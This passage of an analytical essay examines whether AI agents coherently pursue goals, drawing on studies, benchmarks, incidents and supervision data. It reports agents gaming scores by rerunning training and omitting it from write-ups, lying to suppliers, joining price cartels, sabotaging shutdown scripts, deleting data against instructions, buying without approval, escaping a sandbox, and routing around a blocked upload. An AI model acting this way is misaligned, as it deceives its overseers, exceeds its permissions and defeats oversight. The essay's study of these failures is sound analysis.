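*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that some agents lose track of early instructions, some never look for information they need, and some have the wrong values. The post predicts that the first failure causes most of the incoherence on long runs, which would favour the sceptic, because losing track of instructions is weak agency. This prediction is based on the writer's experience with coding agents, not on an experiment. The post proposes testing it by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision that went wrong and seeing whether the agent now gets it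 right. The test would need a control, because a reminder might also help an agent that had not lost its instructions, much as telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers.

### Different outputs, same goal

The main objection to inferring a system's goals from error-incoherence is that a system can pursue one goal and still produce different results. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability. Another reader of RobertM's post complained that the study's definition would count such play as heavily incoherent, however good it was. This doesn't affect the study's own tests, since no model benefits from randomising its answer to a chemistry question. It would matter for an agent that negotiates prices or guards a network, because being predictable is a weakness in those tasks.

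Imperfect skill is a more common reason for varying results, as with a basketball player who misses 30% of her free throws. We have to look at what differs between an agent's attempts to tell whether it has imperfect skill or keeps losing track of its goal.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did this for 19 tasks. Its ten simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The agents used tools in a fairly similar sequence from run to run (average similarity 0.87), but the details they gave the tools, such as search terms, varied more (0.69). The agents seem to have mostly kept to a plan and filled it in differently each time, which fits the basketball player better than the forgetful one. However, a shared sequence could also be a habit. An agent that calls the right tool with the wrong date has also still failed the traveller.

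In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models ranked in the same order for run-to-run consistency on coding tasks as on research questions, with Claude the most consistent and Llama the least. On ten coding tasks, Claude solved 58% and Llama 4%. The more successful model was therefore also the more consistent, which is the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

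Graham and colleagues add that a coherent system's behaviour might also vary because a question is ambiguous or because the system has no preference. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save and seemed to have a probabilistic preference for some nations. When a later team gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Sonnet 4's changing replies about being disconnected may have a similar cause.

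To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with a single clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously better answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Replies from the 16 commercial models, which included Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 replies expressed the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Three of the models, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, had also been in the hot mess study.

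The test can detect incoherence. Graham and colleagues gave it to a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on code with hidden security flaws. Asked 20 times who it was, the model gave five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave one. But they designed the test to register only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim that it proves commercial models coherent. The test also doesn't involve tools or long runs, so a model that always gives the same advice about drink-driving might still act incoherently by the fortieth step of a booking.

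### Consistency within a single run

One of the study's authors conceded in a comment on RobertM's post that "coherence" was a confusing word, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more exactly. The same comment lists kinds of coherence that the study did not examine, such as whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the first version of the team's blog post, which he called sloppy in parts, and the team toned down its claims.

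That omission matters for the arguments about catastrophe, which require a system to hold a goal through one long run but don't require every copy to hold the same goal. An agent might settle on a different wrong plan in each run and follow it to the end, so its failures would look random across runs. David Johnston, who defended the study on LessWrong, considered such a system and thought it would be unstable, because if it forgot what it was doing yesterday, it would be likely to pick a new goal today. But a commercial agent's scaffold keeps feeding the earlier text back to the model, so a plan from the first step can still guide the fiftieth.

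Johnston's own case for the study is more persuasive. A system with strong general abilities and the wrong goal would keep taking the best route to that goal, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not like that. He thought it fair to call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

The evidence is weak partly because the errors came from tests. RobertM points out that a model hiding its aims would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so its only errors would be ordinary slips and it would look incoherent and friendly. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model's failures would count as bias, but that is true only once the model begins to act on its aims. Reward-seeking, in which a system tries to score well with whatever grades it, would also be a consistent error,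 but it would not count as an error on a task where the grader was also the test.

RobertM also asked whether anyone should feel reassured by a model whose variance was a thousand times its bias. Sohl-Dickstein thought so, because any wrong goal such a model pursued would probably differ across copies or change over time. But bias's share of the error depends on how often each kind of failure occurs in the test, so a thousand wrong dates can outweigh one theft that the agent would repeat whenever it had the chance.

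## How deployed agents keep to a goal or lose it

One theft among a thousand wrong dates is easy to miss in an average, so we also need to examine failures individually. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to change a flight to Thursday for at most $50. An agent that drifts into a chat about baggage and never changes the flight has lost the goal. One that misreads the fare rules still has the goal but lacks a skill. One that pays $400 for the change seems to have pursued part of the request past the traveller's limit, but the limit may instead have stopped affecting the agent by the time it paid. Several of the best-known agent failures are ambiguous in this way.

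### Six days to write a paper

The Princeton-led experiment described earlier is useful for studying how agents lose goals, because its runs lasted for days and the team studied the logs. In this experiment, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' attempts. One question was whether researchers can break down and control a language model's personality traits by editing the model itself. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is becoming less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of credit for running the model, a separate computing budget, and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24.

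On a 1-to-6 scale like the one conference reviewers use, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after trying a few that didn't. Yet the agents searched the literature, repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, apart from one scaffold bug that the team had to fix. Of the eleven collaborators who predicted how this part of the work would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

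The agents committed to an approach early. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of the first of its three ideas looked promising. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial data, and didn't change course even though it had more than 100 hours left.

Nothing drew the agents away from their work, as usually happens when agency is weak. They kept revising through repeated rounds of automated review, mostly by adding caveats, although the reviewer built into their scaffold never recommended acceptance. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Finishing a paper evidently influenced what they did more than the quality of the answer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design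 may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that there wasn't one worth writing.

The personality agent used just over a third of its credit and the detector agent about 40%. Leaving the rest unspent looks like weakness of will, as when a man watches films instead of doing his tax return. One of the two agents declared the project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people, who work much more slowly. When the team gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, the software around the model, the agent instead spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It had almost nothing left for writing the paper, with nearly 100 hours still to go. That looks like poor planning rather than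 a lack of persistence. However, the scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left, so some of the persistence came from the scaffold.

The best evidence that the agents lost track of their instructions is that they ignored some of the smaller ones, including rules about exploration that they had acknowledged early on. Only one agent used the paid review tool that the team had provided for both. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and a conference could have rejected them unread for that alone.

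Kirgis and colleagues partly blame compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the text in an agent's loop with a summary when the text grows too long for the model. A rule that the summary omits can no longer affect what the agent does. The scaffold bug also forced 14 resets in the detector run and five in the personality run, and each reset lost more of the earlier text. The main goal survived the compaction and the resets. Any summary of the project would probably mention that it was supposed to end in a paper, but could easily leave out a page limit.

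### Fishing for a better score

The team found no sign that its agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Two later tests of research agents found a good deal of this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked to invent a better way to train a language model. Their results were compared with those of a technique from a paper neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gains, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

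When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs. If a new method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Reporting that run would make the method look effective. Both agents noted in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own.

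Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Given what the agents wrote while working, confusion seems the least likely. The agents lacked the skill to make the discovery, but rerunning the training was a sensible way to raise the number once the honest methods had failed. The requirement that the number reflect a real improvement had little effect on them.

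In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They asked scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit. The researchers restarted any agent that stopped before finishing, up to five times. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers didn't match the records in 85, and 68 papers described unfinished work as complete.

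The score was zero partly because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. Most papers lacked some required file or record, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84% of the requirements specific to each project, and 11 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check. GPT-5.6 Sol had six papers pass that check, Claude Opus 5.5 had four, and the other six agents had none. But the grader was also GPT-6 Astra, so it may have been lenient with its own papers.

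Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent accepted inadequate checks of its own work. In one case, Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but listed experiments for only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything was finished, but based it on the same list, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs had never started. An agent that no longer cared about its plan would be unlikely to have written a checker for it, so this looks like a missing skill.

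In 21 attempts, by contrast, agents cut the scope of the project without permission, for example by running fewer experiments than the task required. They had time and computing power left, so these cases fit weak pursuit of the assigned goal better. But each agent's longer runs met about the same share of conditions as its shorter ones. If its goals had faded steadily, the longer runs should have done worse, unless they were on easier papers.

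Newer models also fall short on long, loosely specified work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A shop in an office

Running a shop takes longer than answering a research question and has a simpler measure of success. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, Claudius, lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), it used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools and a second agent as its chief executive. The shop then rarely had a losing week, but it still failed in some ways.

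Some of the failures came from ignorance. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Then another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures, and the chief executive agent cancelled the plan.

On some nights the two agents lost track of their goal. Staff would arrive in the morning to find that the agents had spent hours exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This is a very clear case of weak agency, because nothing had prevented them from looking for suppliers, yet they had stopped discussing the shop. More forceful instructions eventually ended these exchanges.

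Claudius's discounts are harder to classify. Anthropic introduced the chief executive agent partly to stop Claudius from giving them to anyone who asked, and discounts did fall by about 80%. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop more than a discount would have. Anthropic suspects the cause was the models' training to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

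If Anthropic is right, the agents found other ways to please customers when one way became harder, and philosophers count that kind of flexibility as a sign of having a goal. A steady goal of pleasing customers would then explain the shop's losses better than a lack of goals would. But the agents might just have had a habit of agreeing with whoever had written to them last, and we can't tell which from the sales figures.

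Anthropic got better results by making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A procedure like this can make up for a missing skill, but it also reminds the agent of its goal at every sale, so the better results don't show whether Claudius had lacked the skill or had failed to keep to its goal.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, also tests agents in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and pay $2 a day for the location, while some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

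The best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate for the whole simulated year. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Grok 4.3, an older model, had finished with $35. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that today's agents can't keep a goal for long, even though a simulated year passes much faster than a real one and the agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Some agents keep a goal through thousands of steps and many setbacks, at least when the goal is a single number.

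Some agents also pursue their goal in ways that a real owner might not want. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competitor matched it. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a wrong figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had never been charged for. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every game against rival agents.

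Lying to get a lower price is an effective way to raise the balance, so this misconduct is evidence of a strong goal. It is less clear whether the agents went beyond their instructions, because under those instructions only the balance would count. An agent can also keep to a goal for a year without such tactics. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, and Andon Labs says that it never lied. Opus 5.5 invented prices, but it never colluded, though it considered doing so about thirty times.

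An agent can also score low for reasons that have little to do with how strongly it holds its goal. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled the benchmark's paper and suspected throughout that it was being tested. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. A human manager who thought every supplier was an actor might buy just as timidly, even if she very much wanted to make a profit.

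Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In early December 2026 all 15 businesses were losing money. Their losses ranged from $18 to $503, and together they had made only twelve sales. Many new businesses run by people also lose money at first, and we can't tell from a loss whether an agent gave up or kept trying at something it was bad at.

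### Putting a goal under pressure

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) isolates one way agents fail, goal drift, which is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. The researchers had agents trade in a simulated stock market. In some runs, the agents encountered competing goals along the way. In others, they first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the original one and then return to it. The researchers compared the agents' choices in these runs with their choices when nothing was drawing them away from the original goal.

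All of the agents drifted somewhat, and they drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period or when someone was pushing them off course. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The models are now old, but Arike and colleagues identified a likely cause of the drift that is still of interest. As the text grew longer, the agents increasingly continued whatever pattern it already contained. An agent that has bought one kind of stock fifty times tends to buy it again, even if its instructions now require something else. A goal could plausibly lose its influence on an agent in this way even though the instruction is still in the text.

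*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, and most resisted the pressure that had made the older ones drift. But when the researchers started the newer models partway through the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same wrong direction. This looks like brittle agency rather than weak agency. The situation is realistic, because an agent may well have to take over another's unfinished work.

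### Eggs, a database and an inbox

In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's approval before buying anything.

Operator may have been overzealous. People who look for eggs usually want them, so it may have gone ahead and bought some, ignoring the limit on its authority. Alternatively, it may have kept track of the request poorly. Fowler had asked for cheap eggs, and a purchase at $31.43 suggests that Operator had lost track of the price as well as the need for approval. An agent eager to serve the whole request would have taken the price into account.

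The second case is more serious. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it to make no further changes without permission, it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it.

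The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when it saw empty results from the database. That explanation deserves little weight, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whatever the real cause. If the agent was trying to repair an apparent fault, it was pursuing the goal of working software in violation of a limit that Lemkin had set. But the deletion also destroyed part of what he was trying to build, so it is a poor example of single-minded pursuit. It fits an agent that had lost track of both the limit and the purpose of the project. It could also reflect a lack of skill, if the agent misjudged what the command would do.

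In the third case, the user had a good idea of what had happened inside the loop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, the scaffold that Kirgis and colleagues used, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It had followed this rule on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting messages in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. By her account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary omitted her instruction.

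If Yue's account is right, the request to tidy the inbox remained in the text, but the condition attached to it didn't. The agent then pursued what was left of the request quite competently. From the outside this looks like zeal, because the agent cleared the inbox at great speed and carried on while its user protested. The research papers that ran onto a tenth page show the same pattern, with milder consequences.

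### Telling a forgetful agent from an overzealous one

If an agent broke a condition because it forgot, a better memory would make such failures less common. But if the agent understood the condition and broke it anyway to get the job done, a better memory would only make it more effective.

The logs are the first thing to check. Forgetting is enough to explain the failure if the condition was missing from the text the model received when it acted. If the condition was there, and the model's reasoning mentioned it just before the model broke it, forgetting is ruled out. The reruns in InnovationEval come close to the second case, because both agents recognised that they were inflating their scores and did it anyway.

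Most cases will fall somewhere between, with the condition still in the text but not mentioned in the reasoning. Somebody then has to run the agent again to find out why it broke the condition. Suppose the flight agent must wait for the customer's approval before it pays. The fare stays the same in half of the runs and is about to rise in the other half, where waiting could lose the cheap seat. An agent that breaks the rule mostly when the fare is about to rise is putting the booking ahead of the rule, while one that breaks it equally often in both sets of runs is probably just losing track of it.

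Forgetting should also affect both permissions and prohibitions. If the traveller says that the agent may spend up to $50 without asking, a forgetful agent will sometimes ask anyway or refuse to pay at all. An overzealous agent will overlook prohibitions much more often than permissions. Hiding the breach also suggests overzealousness rather than forgetting, since an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to conceal breaking it. Leaving the breach out of a write-up is weaker evidence than lying about it, because agents leave out many things.

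A single incident can't settle the matter, because these tests depend on how often an agent does something under different conditions, and Lemkin and Fowler each saw one run. The companies that sell the agents are better placed to run these tests, since they can keep the logs and restart an agent many times from the step before it went wrong.

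## What human supervision says about an agent

Premise 3 holds that the people who deploy agents choose to supervise them heavily, and that this shows agents cannot pursue a goal on their own. The first claim was largely true in 2025 but has become less so. The second is a weak inference, because people have several reasons to supervise an agent, and at least one of them gets stronger as the agent gets better.

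### How closely people watch

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of agents inside companies in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The flight change described earlier takes about eight rounds of the loop, so nearly half of these agents would have stopped for a person before finishing it.

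The teams restricted their agents in other ways too. Sixteen of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each step. Another agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. When the software supplies the plan, an agent has little opportunity to show whether it could have kept to one.

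These figures are a year old, and the teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own contacts and events at Berkeley, and they present the results as a description of how builders work rather than as fixed percentages for the whole industry.

Coding agents have more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from a user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

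Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. According to Anthropic, beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Part of the trend may arise because people who distrusted the product from the start are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

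By the summer of 2026, some people were delegating jobs much longer than five steps. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. One such request is weak evidence of what a user usually delegates.

### What an approval is worth

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An experiment suggests that many weren't reading them, though the actions they approved may have been good. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with one for a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.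 The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so real users might be more careful with their own code. Still, premise 3 requires the person to do something the agent cannot, and a person who approves nearly everything contributes little.

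Even a careful approver who can only say yes or no can't keep an agent on its goal. Suppose the flight agent has drifted into a conversation about baggage and asks whether it may add a bag. Refusing stops it from adding the bag but doesn't bring it back to the flight. Somebody has to remind it of the request, and how often people need to do this would be far better evidence about its goals than the number of approvals.

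People do steer at other points. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though a user may reject a plan because of a preference that the original request never mentioned. In Anthropic's February study, Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most commonly, in 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Losing track of the task is not among the common causes Anthropic lists, although some of the "corrections" could well be cases of it.

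The agent also asks for some of the supervision. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and when it stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. An agent can ask such a question while still pursuing its goal. Anthropic trains Claude to ask these questions, and acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or ask at the wrong moment.

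### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, and in the autumn of 2026 three of them published figures on how much the agents do without people. OpenAI published its figures in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

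OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the trend. The effect could be large, because the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, agents would complete about 36% overall. If monitoring grew to 40%, they would complete about 47%, even if no agent had improved. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, found that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring. It also found that they were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would tend to lower the success rate, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger than the doubling suggests.

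In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is compatible with AI writing most of the code, since an agent could write every line of a change that a person had specified, sent back for revision and approved. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes Google's claim that AI generates three quarters of its new code, which human developers then review.

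In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, and people supervised the work Claude led. Here too, Claude wrote a much larger share than it led. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report as saying Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software.

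These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because one laboratory could produce all three kinds. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equal tasks in a week, each ending in one code change. People do 50 themselves and delegate the other 50. Agents finish 23 of the delegated tasks alone, and a person helps with the remaining 27, although the agent makes most of the decisions in 10 of those. OpenAI's method would give 46%, the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without intervention. Google DeepMind's would give 77%, the share of code changes that need a person. A method like Anthropic's would give 33%, the share of the work that agents lead. The figures also can't be converted into one another, because the companies relied on different judges and looked at different kinds of work.

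OpenAI's figure bears most directly on premise 3 because it reports interventions by task length. If needing help shows that an agent can't carry a goal, needing help less often should show that it is getting better at this. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, the share that agents didn't complete alone fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents are far from coherent goal pursuit, at least for tasks of a few hours.

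### Why people supervise

Premise 3 assumes that people step in because the agent would fail without them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) interprets Pan and colleagues' results this way, arguing that builders limit agents because current models "have not yet achieved the reliability required for extended autonomous operation." If that is the main reason, people should intervene less often as models improve, with a sharp drop when a better model comes out, and most often on the hardest tasks.

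Some of the data fit. Besides the rise at OpenAI, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. When Pan and colleagues asked builders for their top development priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But the builders were describing what they were working on, not why a person has to sign off, and a company's lawyers might have answered differently.

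The other predictions fit the data less well. The longest Claude Code turns grew steadily through several model releases, with no jump at any of them. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them, and experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Whatever the reason, people supervised least where agents were presumably most likely to fail. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the pattern is hard to explain by incapacity alone.

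Rare, expensive errors give people a reason to supervise even a very reliable agent. Suppose checking an action takes a dollar's worth of somebody's time. One agent gets one action in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs $50. Perfect checking would save 50 cents per action, so it isn't worth doing. A second agent gets only one action in 10,000 wrong, but the mistake destroys a database worth $100,000. Perfect checking would now save $10 per action. The agent that is a hundred times more reliable is the one with a supervisor. (If the checker catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, the saving falls to $1.36, and the supervisor is barely worth paying.)

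If this explanation is right, then as models improve, people should stop supervising them first where mistakes do little harm or can be undone, and much later elsewhere. This is roughly what has happened. Since August, Claude Code has by default no longer required individual and small-team customers to approve each action, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The companies in Pan and colleagues' study often tried agents on their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage and an expert was nearby to catch them.

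If people supervise agents because of law and liability, that supervision should continue until the rules change, however good the model becomes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends leaving the user in charge of high-stakes expert work where a lack of involvement could create accountability problems or legal consequences. United Airlines' ban on outside booking agents fits this explanation, since CBS News attributes the ban partly to a possible breach of federal rules. But none of the usage studies follows regulated and unregulated work over time, so the available data hardly test it.

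The same essay argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if its job is narrow enough. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's standard setting on 14 August, for example, people could start new sessions with the same models as the day before and approve far fewer actions. The software check replaced most of the approvals, but like them, it mainly blocks actions and doesn't tell the agent what to achieve. If people's approvals had been keeping the agents on task, removing them should have done visible damage. But Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the new mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway.

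Some developers also value human involvement for its own sake. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but it has since begun to talk about a "tandem" of people and machines. A headline in The Decoder quotes the company's reasoning: *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Pan and colleagues similarly expect that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, not just as a stopgap until models improve.

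Supervision motivated by distrust, unlike supervision motivated by incapacity, should increase as agents become more capable, because a more capable system can do more harm if it acts against its users' wishes. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters when the model came out that greater autonomy requires greater trust. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox during testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

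OpenAI's response is an unusually clear case of distrust leading a company to restrict its agents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. On 7 August it found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Researchers turned to other models because OpenAI had tightened control over Astra, and it had done so because Astra seemed too capable. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat the limits on Astra that week as a sign of weak abilities.

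An agent's persistence can be a reason to distrust it. At Anthropic, an agent was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check stopped it. Like the squirrel at the bird feeder, the agent met an obstacle and found another way. It needed supervision because it kept pursuing its task after a setback, yet under premise 3 the block would count as evidence that it was unable to do so.

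At OpenAI, agents needed less help during the same months that the company restricted them more. A single measure of "how much people supervise agents" would combine the two, even though help suggests that an agent can't do something and restriction may mean that it can. Only help is relevant to premise 3, and we would still need to know whether the agent needed a skill, a fact or a reminder of its goal.

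### Dogs on leads

Commercial agents can be a misleading guide to what agents are able to do, because companies choose what to sell partly by whether they can control it. Pan and colleagues found that organisations deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. Research prototypes in their survey ran for considerably more steps than deployed agents. Only one of the 20 teams they interviewed let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox. Some teams kept an older model in service because a newer one had broken their prompts and scaffolds, so their products didn't fairly represent the publicly available models either.

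Selection may also make commercial agents more reliable and persistent than the average prototype, since companies drop products that fail too often and agents that wander off task are hard to sell. But the argument's conclusion is about current systems in general, and a survey of products can't include the best counterexample, which would be a system that pursues goals so persistently that its developer won't release it.

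Such systems may exist. On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

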